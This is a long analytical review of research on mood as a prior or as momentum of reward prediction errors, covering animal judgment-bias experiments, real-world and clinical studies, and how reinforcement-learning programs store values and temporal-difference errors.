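The last three people differ in their parameters but behave almost identically. A stronger safe bias can cancel out a lower loss weight at nearly all stakes. Fitting the model gave this combination for the bare room, where people's choices had not differed significantly from those in the pleasant room. A parameter recovery test with the same 250 trials would show how reliably the model can separate safe bias from loss weight.

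The p-values are also probably too small. The researchers fitted the model to each room separately, which pulls each person's estimates toward the average for that room. In the first session, this procedure gave a p-value below 0.0001 for a difference in noise, but fitting everyone together gave 0.052. However, separate parameters for the two rooms described the main session better than shared ones, so the groups may have differed in some way.

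Even a reliable difference in bias might not be a difference in priors. The model assumes a flat prior, meaning that people consider every tilt equally likely before they see the patch, so the pessimistic prior is an interpretation of δ. If someone believes in advance that the odds are 60 to 40 in favor of the losing side, but has no view about the size of the tilt, then by the choice rule they need 1.5 times as much evidence to press the risky key. A loss weight of 1.5 has the same effect, whatever the stakes, so their pessimism would raise C and leave δ unchanged. On this reading, the bare-room group was the more optimistic one, because its loss weight was lower.

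A different kind of pessimist might expect patches to lean slightly toward the losing side on average. That belief would act mostly like a negative δ. An experimenter could test which parameter reflects such a prior in practice by making 60 percent of the patches lean toward the losing side, telling people so, and seeing which estimate changes.

### Before or after the cue

The speed of a choice is another clue to its source. In a drift-diffusion model, a decision-maker who is biased before seeing the cue starts closer to one of the two thresholds. If the bias arises while they are looking at the cue, the evidence seems to drift toward one side. If mood acts as a prior, it should most naturally bias the starting point.

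Davidson, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Negative Affect and Dispositional Pessimism on Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, tested this online with 516 people and a preregistered analysis plan. Correctly identifying which way a patch leaned earned a notional £4 for one direction and £1 for the other, while a wrong answer earned nothing. The ambiguous patches tilted by only a twentieth of a degree. People who reported more symptoms of anxiety or depression over the previous two weeks chose the £4 key less often for these patches. The study did not establish a similar link with pessimism as a personality trait.

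Anxiety and depression were associated with a lower drift rate, so the bias seemed to arise during the decision. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which mood biases the choice before the cue appears, but it doesn't rule out a prior that people keep applying while they weigh the evidence. Because the rewards were always £4 and £1, the result could also mean that people with more symptoms cared less about the larger reward. For a completely ambiguous patch, the £4 key is worth £2 on average and the £1 key 50 pence, so someone indifferent to money would choose the £4 key less often and appear pessimistic.

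The association is probably weak. Davidson and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a correlation of −0.13, the value an earlier study had found between depression scores and optimistic choices. A correlation of that size accounts for less than 2 percent of the differences between people. They could not separate the effects of anxiety from those of depression, because the same people tended to score high on both.

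### What a recent reward does to the next choice

A judgment-bias test involves rewards and punishments, which could change the mood it is supposed to measure. Neville, Dayan and colleagues (2021) made use of this in *Dissecting the links between reward and loss, decision-making, and self-reported affect*. Their 39 students held down a key while watching a cloud of moving dots for two seconds. Holding on until the end won money if the dots moved one way and lost money if they moved the other way. Letting go in time avoided both outcomes. The possible win varied for 20 students and the possible loss for the other 19, and after every ten trials they all rated how pleasant and how aroused they felt.

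The students felt better when recent outcomes were better than expected (positive prediction errors), and when the latest trial had a larger possible win or a smaller possible loss. Their average recent earnings had no significant effect on their mood (p = 0.11). This fits the momentum model better than a theory in which mood reflects the level of reward, although a sample of 39 could easily miss a modest effect of earnings.

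Prediction errors had no detectable effect on the students' choices. But students became more cautious after a good outcome and when their average earnings had recently been high (p < 0.001 for both). The researchers had expected good experiences to make people bolder. Students who reported more pleasant feelings overall also tended to be more cautious, though not significantly (p = 0.06).

In this test, the experiences that changed people's feelings were not the ones that changed their choices. If the rewards had worked by improving mood and so raising the prior, high earnings should have made people feel better and take more risks, but they did neither. The researchers suggest that people who are doing badly have less to lose. People might also have expected worse luck after a win, which would change the prior independently of mood.

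The direction of the key press also matters. In Harding's test, a rat that failed to respond looked pessimistic, whereas here a student who lost track of time and held on too long looked optimistic. The fitted model therefore included uncertainty about time, and students who felt worse seemed to judge time less accurately (p = 0.01).

In Neville, King and colleagues (2020), *Reward and punisher experience alter rodent decision-making in a judgement bias task*, rats behaved much like the students. A rat started each trial by putting its snout in a trough, which set off a tone. If it kept its snout there for two seconds, it received a sugar pellet after one tone and a puff of air after another. Before each test session, the rats spent time in a different box, where they received sugar pellets, air puffs, or recordings of the ultrasonic calls that rats make in pleasant or unpleasant situations.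 Fourteen rats completed the experiment, and each received every treatment.

The rats were more cautious after sugar than after air puffs (p = 0.02), the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. The recorded calls made no difference. In the fitted model, sugar increased the weight of punishment relative to reward by about 20 percent and shifted the bias toward caution. The statistical comparison clearly favored a model with no bias term, but the researchers kept the term to get a fuller picture of the possible causes. Since a change in either the bias or the punishment weight can explain the same behavior, the safer conclusion is that sugar made the rats more cautious through one or the other.

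A separate test supports a change in value. When the rats had to press a lever more and more times for each pellet, they pressed 167 times on average after the unpleasant treatments and 159 times after the pleasant ones (p = 0.03). Being already full of sugar is unlikely to explain why they pressed less after the pleasant treatments. They could get at most 36 pellets in the treatment and the test together, whereas rats in earlier work ate 50 in about five minutes. They also did not become more cautious during a session, as they should have if they were filling up.

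Neville and colleagues offer two other explanations for the rats' behavior. Rewards may be worth more to an animal in a bad mood, as Iigaya and colleagues had suggested for people. Or the rats may have felt relief on leaving the box with the air puffs and disappointment on leaving the one with the sugar. If so, the test worked as intended, but the experimenters were wrong about which rats were in the better mood. Continuing the treatments during the test would remove this ambiguity, because the rats could not be relieved or disappointed that a treatment had ended.

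### Surprises before and during a test

Relief is a prediction error, so it is the kind of event that should matter most in the momentum model. Raoult and colleagues scored 162 animal tests for mismatches with expectation, rating the treatment and the test itself separately. Where the test itself involved no mismatch, experimenters got the result they had predicted about 20 percentage points more often if the treatment had involved none either, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.24). The difference was clearer (p = 0.03) when they left out 24 tests of long-standing conditions, such as a history of poor welfare. In both analyses, the direction was the opposite of what the theory implies.

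The stronger association, between the results and surprises during the test (p = 0.00007), is based on 13 tests of unpleasant treatments. In six of these, something about the test was better than the animals had reason to expect, and the results tended to contradict the experimenters' predictions. Four of the six involved release from a short-term stressor. For example, sheep just released from restraint responded more optimistically to ambiguous cues than sheep that had not been restrained.

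The reasoning is partly circular, however. The criteria for a surprise during testing came from studies in which the researchers had pointed to such an effect, including the sheep experiment, where they proposed relief to explain their unexpected result. Scoring that experiment as a case of relief therefore adds little evidence that relief predicts unexpected results. A second scorer, who saw only the methods sections and did not know the hypotheses, initially disagreed with the first on 47 of the 162 tests, mostly because these sections left out necessary details.

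Raoult and colleagues also scored success generously, counting a result as significant if any one of the ambiguous cues had a p-value of 0.05 or less. With three independent cues and no real effect, at least one would meet this threshold about 14 percent of the time.

A later experiment on fish created a surprise deliberately. In *Unexpected appetitive events promote positive affective state in juvenile European sea bass*, Alvarado, Felip and colleagues (2023) trained young fish in a small maze with two opposite arms of different colors. The fish being trained could see another sea bass at the end of one arm, and was chased with a net for five seconds in the other. In the test, the researchers opened an arm halfway between them, marked with both colors, and measured how long the fish took to enter. In a first group of 43 fish, 32 did not enter within the two minutes allowed.

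In the main experiment, half of the fish received a small crustacean, which they had never been given in the maze, about a minute before the ambiguous arm opened. They entered faster than fish that got nothing, and their scores were more optimistic by 1.14 standard deviations (p = 0.007). The effect may have carried over from one type of reward, food, to another, the company of another fish, as would be expected of a general mood.

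The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the researchers excluded fish that did not eat the food, but a fish too frightened to eat would have remained in the control group, which was offered none. Only three of the 30 trained fish are missing from the final comparison, but in groups of 12 and 15 a few timid fish could affect the result. Second, because all of the food was unexpected, the experiment can't show whether surprise was necessary. To test that, researchers would have to give some fish the same crustacean before every trial until they came to expect it.

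Alvarado and colleagues also checked whether food makes fish more willing to explore. They trained other fish with only a rewarded arm, then opened an arm with a new color in a new place. Fish that had just eaten were no quicker to enter it. The researchers take this as evidence that the food affected only how fish interpreted ambiguous cues. But with nine fish in each group, the result is compatible with an effect as large as the one in the main experiment. If there really is no effect, that counts against the idea of mood as a general prior, since a fish that expects good things should expect them in an unfamiliar place too.

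### A change in the learned response curve

An animal trained to tell two colors apart also responds to similar colors. Its responses form a curve that peaks near the rewarded color. Often the peak is slightly beyond that color, on the side away from the unrewarded one, and psychologists call this peak shift. A standard explanation is that the animal learns to approach colors like the rewarded one and avoid colors like the unrewarded one, and that its response is the difference between the two tendencies.

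Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, propose that a good experience changes this curve and that the change only looks like optimism. They used six colors, from green (A) to blue (F). Bumblebees learned that flowers of color C held sugar solution and flowers of color F held only water. Half the bees then received a drop of stronger sugar solution. Finally, each bee explored 24 flowers without sugar, four of each color, and the researchers counted its first 20 visits.

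As in a typical judgment-bias study, the bees that had received the drop visited color D, between the trained colors, more often than the others (by 1.6 visits, p = 0.04). But they also visited color B, on the far side of the rewarded color, less often (by 1.5 visits, p = 0.06), which means they showed less peak shift. Strang and Muth suggest that the drop narrowed the range of colors the bees avoided.

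A simple calculation shows that this could work. It assumes that attraction follows a bell curve centered on C with a standard deviation of 1.5 color steps, and that avoidance follows a bell curve centered on F that is 0.8 times as high. A bee's response to a color is attraction minus avoidance, or zero if avoidance is stronger. The table shows how 20 visits would divide when the avoidance curve has a standard deviation of two steps, and when it narrows to one.

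| Color | Response, broad avoidance | Visits | Response, narrow avoidance | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 3.5 | 0.41 | 2.8 |
| B | 0.69 | 6.5 | 0.80 | 5.5 |
| C (sugar) | 0.74 | 7.0 | 0.99 | 6.8 |
| D | 0.32 | 3.0 | 0.69 | 4.8 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F (water) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Visits to D go up and visits to B go down, while visits to the two trained colors hardly change, much as in the experiment. The calculation doesn't use the bee's belief about how common sugar is. Visits to B fall even though the bee's response to B has become stronger, because the total is fixed at 20 and any extra visits to D must come from other colors. An optimistic prior that drew bees to D could therefore also reduce visits to B, so the drop in visits to B is poor evidence for either account.

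In two further experiments, Strang and Muth removed the peak shift to see whether the apparent optimism would disappear with it. In one, they trained bees on color C alone, with no unrewarded color. In the other, bees learned to tell D from F, which are closer together, and their responses peaked sharply at D. In both experiments, the drop of sugar solution had no significant effect on which colors the bees visited.

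These results fit the response-curve account, but a prior could also explain them. Bees that had never seen an unrewarded color had no reason to treat D as lying between something good and something bad. The bees trained on D and F told the colors apart so well that little ambiguity was left for a prior to influence. Each group also had only 16 bees, and the effect in the first experiment was barely significant, so two failures to replicate it are not surprising.

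The bees' choices reveal a flaw in the simple choice rule, in which evidence for food grows with a cue's distance from the bad one. Under that rule, bees trained on D and F should have visited A, B and C at least as often as D, but they visited D far more often. A realistic version of the prior account would have to include a third possibility, that an unfamiliar color means something the animal knows nothing about.

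Strang and Muth point out that hunger can change response curves too. Hungry pigeons respond to a wider range of colors around a rewarded one. That might be why underfed sheep looked optimistic in a judgment-bias test and recently fed dogs looked pessimistic, the opposite of what their presumed moods would suggest.

To separate a prior from a change in the response curve, an experiment needs cues on both sides of the rewarded one, presented one at a time so that more responses to one don't mean fewer to another. In the table, untreated bees respond about equally to A and D. If a treat narrows the range of colors they avoid, their response to D should double while their response to A hardly changes. If it makes them expect food in general, both responses should rise by similar amounts. Procenko and colleagues' results from stressed bees can't distinguish between these explanations, because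 every color tested was either a trained color or between the trained colors.

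## Mood in daily life and in patients

In the gambling games, half the effect of a win on happiness fades within about a minute. If surprises shape moods as well as passing feelings, their effects should last longer when more is at stake. If mood disorders arise as the models predict, patients should differ from other people in some measurable part of the process.

### Exam grades

In 2020 William Villano and colleagues tested the first idea with students waiting for exam grades. The University of Miami's *The highs and lows of expectation in the real world* (2020) explains that people in laboratory studies of prediction error usually have little at stake, whereas students care deeply about grades.

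The 249 students predicted their grade soon after each midterm exam. After looking up the real grade, they rated their feelings every 45 minutes for about eight hours. The researchers used 93 students to choose a model and the other 156 to test it. In the test group, positive feelings depended on the prediction error (weight 3.10, standard error 0.43) but not detectably on the grade itself (weight 0.21, standard error 0.21). Negative feelings depended on both, but mostly on the prediction error. The effect of the prediction error halved in about six hours for positive feelings and about eight hours for negative feelings.

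If the grade itself has a weight near zero, a student who expects 90 and gets 80 should feel worse than one who expects 60 and gets 70. This is close to a pure prediction-error model. In the Belgian replication of the gambling game, happiness was only about 60 percent of the way from depending on reward alone to depending on prediction error alone.

But these students formed their own expectations, which may reflect their goals. A student who needs an 80 to stay on a premedical course may predict an 80 and feel bad about anything lower because it misses the goal, not because it misses the prediction. Students also tend to lower their expectations while they wait, so a prediction made just after the exam can overstate what they expect when they open the result. Telling a random half of a class that the grading had been harsh would change expectations without changing grades or goals.

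*Depression is associated with blunted affective responses to naturalistic reward prediction errors* (Villano and Heller, 2024) used the same method with about 700 chemistry students. According to the model, a grade 15 points above the prediction raised positive feelings by 0.71 of a student's usual standard deviation, and a grade 15 points below lowered them by 1.94. After seven and a half hours, these effects had shrunk to 0.14 and 0.65.

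Villano and Heller conclude that bad surprises have larger effects than good ones. If so, a student whose good and bad surprises were equally common would still feel worse than usual on average, contrary to the simplest momentum model. However, the same figures would arise if seeing any grade lowered positive feelings by about 0.6 and a 15-point surprise then raised or lowered them by 1.3. Data from students whose grades matched their predictions could distinguish the two explanations, because only the second implies that these students felt worse than usual.

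### Brain signals and mood over a week

In *Decodability of Reward Learning Signals Predicts Mood Fluctuations*, Eldar, Roth and colleagues (2018) followed ten healthy volunteers in their twenties for a week. The volunteers rated their mood on a phone four times a day. Twice a day they also played a game in which they learned which pictures were most likely to earn them a coin worth 6p. During the game, a headband recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG) and a chest strap recorded heart rate. Each volunteer completed 2,316 rounds.

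Their choices fitted a model with two parallel learning processes. Expectations from the fast process were lost by the end of the day, while those from the slow process persisted and even grew by about 5 percent a day. Because each process had its own expectations, every result produced two prediction errors. The researchers trained a program to estimate both errors from the recordings and measured its accuracy in each session.

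Mood tended to be better four hours later when the EEG reflected the fast errors more clearly (regression coefficient 0.025 ± 0.009), and a day later when it reflected the slow errors more clearly (0.053 ± 0.021). The EEG signal for fast errors did not significantly predict mood a day later, and the signal for slow errors did not predict it after four hours. How well heart rate reflected the errors did not predict mood.

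These results fit the idea that people's responsiveness to reward rises and falls, and that mood follows. They don't show that good surprises add up to a good mood. A volunteer who had mostly bad surprises could still have had a clear EEG signal, because the program's accuracy did not depend on whether the surprises were good or bad. Tiredness could also explain the results, since a tired person might produce a noisier recording and feel worse later. The researchers accounted for current mood and performance in the game, but acknowledge that they do not know what the signal's clarity represents psychologically.

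The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears. Eldar and colleagues calculated p-values of 0.003 and 0.0001 by resampling their data, which can give values that are too low with only ten people. If the margins above are standard errors across volunteers, an ordinary t-test would give about 0.02 and 0.03. Neither would remain significant after correcting for the four combinations of sensor and delay the researchers tested.

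Another result from the same week is more directly relevant to the momentum model. In the slow process, the subjective value of a coin changed from session to session, and volunteers later preferred pictures they had learned about when coins seemed more valuable. The momentum model predicts that coins seem most valuable when mood is good. But although the volunteers' moods varied widely, the subjective value of coins was not significantly related to mood at the time or to later changes in mood. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest link, and Eldar and Niv's experiment had already suggested that many healthy people have little or no mood bias.

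### Sports, sunshine and lottery tickets

Surprises that affect a whole city allow much larger samples. Otto and Eichstaedt (2018), in *Real-world unexpected outcomes predict city-level mood states and risk-taking behavior*, analyzed 5.2 million Twitter posts from 27 counties in six American metropolitan areas. A language model estimated how positive each post was. For every major local sports team, the researchers computed a running average of wins and losses with a learning rate of 0.1, then subtracted this average from the latest result to get a prediction error. They did the same for sunshine. They developed the analysis on data from 2012 and tested it on data from 2013.

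Posts were slightly more positive the day after local teams did better than expected (p = 0.01) and on unexpectedly sunny days (p = 0.02). Both coefficients were about 0.0016 per standard deviation of surprise, which Otto and Eichstaedt describe as subtle but comparable to the effect of the seasons. Sunshine had no such effect in Los Angeles, where it varied least.

People bought more lottery tickets on days with more positive posts. A one-standard-deviation rise in this measure of mood was associated with about 0.2 percent more spending in New York and 0.9 percent more in Chicago. The analysis covered only games with fixed odds and prizes, so tickets were not better value on those days.

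These results agree in direction with the laboratory work on happiness and with the experiments in which a good mood made people accept more risk. But the sports result is weak evidence for prediction errors in particular, because a win always produces a positive error and a loss a negative one. If a team usually wins 60 percent of its games, the error is +0.4 after a win and −0.6 after a loss, so residents who simply enjoyed winning would show much the same pattern. A better test would compare wins by favorites with wins by underdogs, using betting odds to measure expectations.

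The lottery results also do not show that mood caused the extra spending, because sunshine also brings people out of their homes and past shops that sell tickets. In a mediation analysis, mood accounted for 18 percent of the link between sunshine and lottery sales in Chicago and 7 percent of the link between sports and sales. In New York, mood explained a statistically significant part of the link with sports but not of the link with sunshine. This analysis assumes that nothing else affects both mood and sales.

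The very small p-value for Chicago (below 0.0001) is doubtful too. It comes from 76,452 daily sales figures for individual postal codes, but the mood data covered only two counties, which gives at most 730 daily mood scores. The people posting on Twitter were also probably not the ones buying the tickets, since Twitter users tend to be younger and better educated than average, and lottery players older and less educated.

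### Depression and anxiety

People with depression often seem emotionally flat, so surprises might affect their mood less. In *Association of Neural and Emotional Impacts of Reward Prediction Errors*, Rutledge, Moutoussis and colleagues (2017) tested this by fitting the happiness equation to ratings from 54 patients with depression and 20 healthy people in the laboratory, and from 1,833 people who played on their phones and filled in a depression questionnaire.

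Prediction errors affected the patients' moods about as strongly as the healthy group's. In a separate gambling task in a brain scanner, the ventral striatum's response to prediction errors also looked normal in 32 of the patients. The clearest difference was in baseline mood, which was lower in people with worse symptoms (the correlation was about −0.5 in the laboratory and −0.30 on phones).

Players in these tasks had nothing to learn. When tasks do require learning, depressed patients often show weaker prediction error signals in the brain, as Kumar, Goer and colleagues (2018) reported in *Impaired reward prediction error encoding and striatal-midbrain connectivity in depression*, a study of 25 unmedicated patients. But learning does not explain all the differences between studies, because *Characterizing anhedonia*, a 2020 review of brain imaging, also describes weaker signals in unmedicated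 patients during tasks that involved little learning. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that the depressed brain computes prediction errors normally but uses them less well.

*Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* proposes another reason why mood's response looked normal. Depression and anxiety usually occur together, and they could have opposite effects that cancel out. The study involved 2,043 people in five experiments. In one, 901 people only filled in questionnaires. In the other four, 1,026 people from the general population and a group of patients with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder played the gambling game. The paper gives the number of patients as 116 in its text and 61 in a figure caption, but 116 must be correct because it brings the total to 2,043.

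The researchers used a statistical model to derive three unrelated scores from the questionnaire answers. The first represents distress common to depression and anxiety, the second represents symptoms specific to depression, such as a lack of pleasure, and the third represents symptoms specific to anxiety. The table shows how symptoms correlated with the weight of prediction errors in the happiness equation.

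| | People | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutledge and colleagues, laboratory (total depression scores) | 74 | −0.13 and −0.15 on two scales, not significant | |
| Rutledge and colleagues, phones (total depression scores) | 1,833 | +0.05 | |
| *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, general population (specific scores) | 1,026 | Stronger than −0.14 in each of three samples | +0.04, +0.05 and +0.19; about +0.08 combined |
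| *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, patients (specific scores) | 116 | −0.22 | −0.10, not significant |

The link with depression was consistent but small. Even in patients, it accounted for only about 5 percent of the differences between people. The link with anxiety was weaker still, reaching significance in only one of the three general samples and running in the opposite direction in patients. The researchers calculate that they would need 1,226 people to have a good chance of detecting it, so the sample of 116 patients was too small to settle whether it exists.

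The 2017 laboratory result is compatible with these figures, because an experiment with 74 people would miss a true correlation of −0.15 about three times in four. The phone result is harder to reconcile with them. A total depression score mostly reflects general distress, which would dilute any effect specific to depression. If the part specific to depression made up 10 percent of the variation in the total score and the rest were unrelated to prediction errors, a correlation of −0.15 would shrink to −0.05. For the correlation to be +0.05 instead, the questionnaire would have to measure mainly anxiety.

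Some people also use only a narrow part of any rating scale, which could make their mood look insensitive. This habit should shrink all the weights in the happiness equation, but only the weight of prediction errors was significantly related to the depression-specific score, which counts against this explanation. The paper also finds that weaker sensitivity explains why depressed people's ratings vary less. This adds little, because prediction errors cause much of the variation in ratings in this game, so a smaller response to them almost guarantees less variation.

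The exam study supports the link with depression in a different setting. Using ordinary total scores, Villano and Heller found that students with more symptoms of depression had a smaller rise in mood after unexpectedly good grades. The difference between a student with moderate depression and one with no symptoms was half a standard deviation. Depressed students also reacted less to unexpectedly bad grades, but the difference was only 0.23 standard deviations, and the paper's abstract reports no effect. Their positive feelings were already low, so a floor effect could explain the smaller drop, but it can't explain the smaller rise, because they had more room to improve. The study found no such link with anxiety.

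Villano and Heller suggest that a surprise's effect on mood depends on what the person takes it to mean. A depressed student can dismiss a good grade as luck, but anyone would attribute a coin-toss win to luck. Their suggestion resembles the amended momentum model, in which a surprise improves mood only if it raises expectations.

Their data also bear on whether depressed people expect too much or too little. Students with more symptoms predicted slightly lower grades, but their actual grades were lower by more, so they were disappointed more often. This fits better with Eldar and colleagues' 2016 proposal that depressed people's expectations stay too high than with rival theories that their expectations fall too low. However, the difference was small, and disappointing grades could have caused some of the symptoms.

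Greater sensitivity to surprise may be more typical of borderline personality disorder, which involves rapid and intense mood changes. *Stronger coupling of emotional instability with reward processing in borderline personality disorder* (Csukly, Farkas and colleagues, 2023) compared 32 patients with 31 healthy people. The patients' moods responded more strongly to prediction errors and to guaranteed amounts, but both differences were barely distinguishable from zero. The study also excluded nine people whose mood hardly changed during the game, so the results may not apply to less reactive patients.

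### Risk-taking in suicidal adolescents

Researchers can use the same gambling game to test whether people who make unusual choices also have unusual feelings about the results. In *Mood computational mechanisms underlying increased risk behavior in adolescent suicidal patients*, Wang, Nan and colleagues (2026) gave the game to 58 adolescent inpatients with suicidal thoughts or behavior, 25 inpatients without them, and 118 healthy adolescents.

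The suicidal patients gambled more than either of the other groups. In a model of their choices, this came from a general tendency to gamble when there was something to gain, whatever the amounts. They did not appear to weigh losses or risks differently.

The mood model suggests that the suicidal patients may have found gambles more attractive because guaranteed amounts affected their mood less than other people's. The results of gambles affected their mood about as much as other people's. Among the suicidal patients, those whose mood responded less to guaranteed amounts tended to gamble more (a correlation of −0.27, p = 0.04).

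This explanation fits only some of the rounds. In rounds with nothing to gain, players chose between a sure loss and a gamble in which they would lose either nothing or a larger amount. A weaker response to sure outcomes should make a sure loss hurt less and reduce the need to gamble to avoid it. Yet the suicidal patients' extra gambling did not differ significantly across rounds with gains, losses or both. The correlation also can't show whether weak feelings about sure outcomes lead to gambling or the other way around.

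The finding also depends partly on the model. Wang and colleagues compared the groups with a version of the happiness equation that includes rewards but leaves out expectations, because that version fit the suicidal patients best. When they used the original equation, the two groups of patients no longer differed significantly in their response to guaranteed amounts. But across all patients, those with more severe suicidal thoughts still responded less (a correlation of −0.24, p = 0.03).

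The version without expectations fitted better than the original equation in both patient groups, but worse in the healthy adolescents. High expectations may therefore do less to spoil a result for these patients. The researchers checked their main findings in 747 people from the general population, but these people were also the largest group to play the gambling game in the study of depression and anxiety, so the two papers are not fully independent.

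### The predicted feedback loop in bipolar disorder

The momentum model's most distinctive clinical prediction is that people with bipolar disorder have a strong mood bias, which keeps their moods cycling. Moningka and Mason looked for this bias in brain scans from an earlier study of 21 patients and 21 healthy people. The patients had gone at least two months without a manic or depressive episode. In each of 272 rounds, participants bet £3 or £9 on a roulette wheel with a known 25 or 75 percent chance of winning.

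The researchers calculated an ordinary prediction error for each result, and a second one that included the distortion a strong mood bias would cause after a run of good or bad results. In patients, activity in the ventral striatum reflected the distortion as well as the ordinary error (p = 0.006), while in healthy people it reflected only the ordinary error.

The direct comparison between the groups was not significant, although these results resemble the predicted difference. The reported p-value of 0.075 is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.15. Some people in the healthy group may also have had a bias, which would make a difference harder to detect. The researchers had also expected the striatum and the insula to be more strongly coupled in patients when the distortion was large. They found the opposite, and suggest that this coupling may normally limit the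 distortion.

The experiment tested only one part of the loop. Participants did not rate their mood during the game, so nobody knows whether the runs of results changed it. Because the task involved no learning, the researchers could not estimate each person's bias. For everyone, they used the average value from Eldar and Niv's participants with high hypomanic scores.

Another imaging study, *Treatment-resistant recurrent unipolar and bipolar depression*, suggests that the brain processes surprises differently in bipolar and ordinary depression. Patients with bipolar depression had stronger prediction-error signals than healthy people in the dorsal anterior cingulate, near the front of the brain. Patients with ordinary depression had weaker signals in the midbrain and the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. The difference in bipolar patients was large, at 1.16 standard deviations,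 but the test statistics imply fewer than 20 people in each group. A stronger response to surprise is also different from a mood bias, in which the response to the same reward changes with mood.

Patients with bipolar disorder have large day-to-day mood swings even when they are not ill enough to be diagnosed with a new episode, and lithium affects these swings. *Neural signatures of risk-taking adaptions across health, bipolar disorder, and lithium treatment* (2025) describes both findings and notes that the evidence for a feedback loop comes from people with mild symptoms. It also mentions a simpler explanation, that good and bad events affect patients more strongly and for longer.

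Daily records could distinguish the two explanations. If patients merely react strongly, their mood should return to its usual level after a good event and stay there until something else happens. If they have a feedback loop, their mood should fall below its usual level after the good spell, even without bad news. Researchers would need to record events as well as moods, since a manic episode can itself cause debts, arguments and other problems that later lower mood. They would also need to measure each person's mood bias beforehand and check whether the people with the strongest bias later had the largest swings.

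### Describing ratings and explaining illness

The happiness equation describes patients' ratings reasonably well. In the 2017 laboratory study, it explained 35 percent of the variation in depressed patients' ratings and 33 percent in healthy people's. But a good fit shows only that the equation can reproduce how ratings changed during a game. Most of the difference between depressed and healthy people appears in the equation's baseline, and a low baseline means little more than that depressed people feel worse.

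A parameter that helps explain an illness should at least predict how the illness will develop. In *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, Hur, Heffner and colleagues (2024) tested whether the baseline does this. In two studies, with 179 and 288 people, participants played the gambling game, filled in a depression questionnaire and wrote for less than ten minutes about their previous two weeks. They repeated the questionnaire three weeks later.

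People with a lower baseline had more symptoms of depression at the start, as in earlier work. The emotional tone of what they had written predicted whether their symptoms would get better or worse, though the baseline did not. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.43 in the first study and 0.17 in the second. Hur and colleagues also found that tone was unrelated to how strongly a person's mood responded to prediction errors, so that response can't explain why tone predicted the changes in symptoms.

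Prediction alone would not establish a cause either, because an early symptom can predict later ones without producing them. A treatment that changed one parameter before it changed the symptoms would provide stronger evidence. The week-long citalopram experiment found a larger good-mood bias in healthy volunteers. Repeating it in depressed patients and following them for two months would show whether those whose bias increased most in the first week later improved most.

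## Value estimates in artificial learners

The values and prediction errors in the momentum model and its rivals come from computer science, so some learning programs already contain most of the components of mood in these theories. Whether such a program is ever in a good or bad state is a separate question that depends on what makes a state good or bad.

### What a learning program stores

A simple example is a program that moves through a tiny maze. The starting square has two exits. The right exit subtracts 4 points and ends the run. The left exit leads to an empty hallway, and reaching the far end adds 10 points and ends the run. For each possible move, the program stores an action value, Q, in points. From these it can work out the value of each square, V.

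In Q-learning, a common method, the program changes an action value after each move. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, give a rule equivalent to

Q ← Q + α[r + γ × (highest Q in the next square) − Q]

Here γ is a discount that makes distant rewards count for less. The part in brackets, the temporal-difference error, compares the estimate before a move with a better-informed one afterward, so it can be large even when no reward has arrived. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a driver who expects a 30-minute trip. Ten minutes in, the driver expects another 35 minutes, for a total of 45, and so has had bad news long before arriving.

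Suppose all the program's values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discount. The first time it goes left, the only error is +10, at the far end of the hallway, which raises the value of walking down the hallway to 5. The second time, entering the hallway produces an error of +5, because the hallway is now worth 5 points. After enough runs through both exits, the values settle at 10 for the left exit, 10 for the hallway and −4 for the right exit, and the errors disappear.

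| Quantity in the mood models | Counterpart in a learning program | Does a standard program have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of an option | Action value, Q | Yes, in Q-learning and similar methods |
| How good the present situation is | State value, V | Yes, stored or calculated from the action values |
| Prior | Initial values | Yes, but a prior that follows recent experience must be added |
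| Reward prediction error | Temporal-difference error | Yes, but the program uses it once and discards it |
| Advantage | Q − V | Only some methods use it |
| Average reward | Estimated reward rate | Only in average-reward learners |
| Mood as a running average of errors | None | Must be added |
| Mood bias | None | Must be added |

Initial values are a poor match for mood as a prior. If the programmer starts every value at 20, both exits yield less than their initial values, so the program tries each of them. One trip through the right exit lowers its value from 20 to 8. The high initial values resemble the inborn optimism that McNamara, Trimmer and Houston describe, but a penalty at one exit has no effect on the values of squares the program has never visited. To make initial values behave like a mood, the programmer would need a rule that lowers them after a run of bad results.

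Programs that use a neural network instead of a table generalize because the same adjustable numbers, called weights, contribute to many estimates. A penalty in one place can therefore lower the estimates for similar places. A mood would also have to affect the estimates for places that are not similar.

### Momentum in training is not a mood

Programmers often train neural networks with momentum, the technique that inspired Bennett and colleagues' theory of mood. *SimHack* (2026), which simulates how a model's behavior shifts during training, uses an update of this form:

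M ← β₁M + (1 − β₁)g

In this equation, g is the latest signal for how the behavior should change, and M is a running average of these signals. The simulated behavior then moves in the direction of M. The equation has the same form as the one for mood in the momentum model, but it averages these signals rather than surprises.

If the maze program alternates between the left exit, which is always 2 points better than expected, and the right exit, which is always 2 points worse, a mood that averages the errors slowly will stay near zero. Momentum keeps a separate average for each value, so it will be about +1 for the left exit and −1 for the right.

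The two averages also cover different periods. A bound in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) implies that when β is 0.9, the past steps in the momentum average have a mean age of at most nine steps. One training step can pool the results of hundreds of attempts at different tasks. Once training ends, the developer no longer needs the momentum record, so the finished model usually doesn't include it.

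### Learning after training ends

Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before releasing it. The equivalent for the maze program is a table that no longer changes. If the prize in the hallway then rose from 10 to 14 points, the program could still calculate an error of +4, but the stored value would remain 10, so the same error would recur on every run. In the momentum model, mood returns to neutral because expectations catch up with rewards. If the program kept averaging its errors but could not learn from them, its mood would stay positive for as long as the prize was 14.

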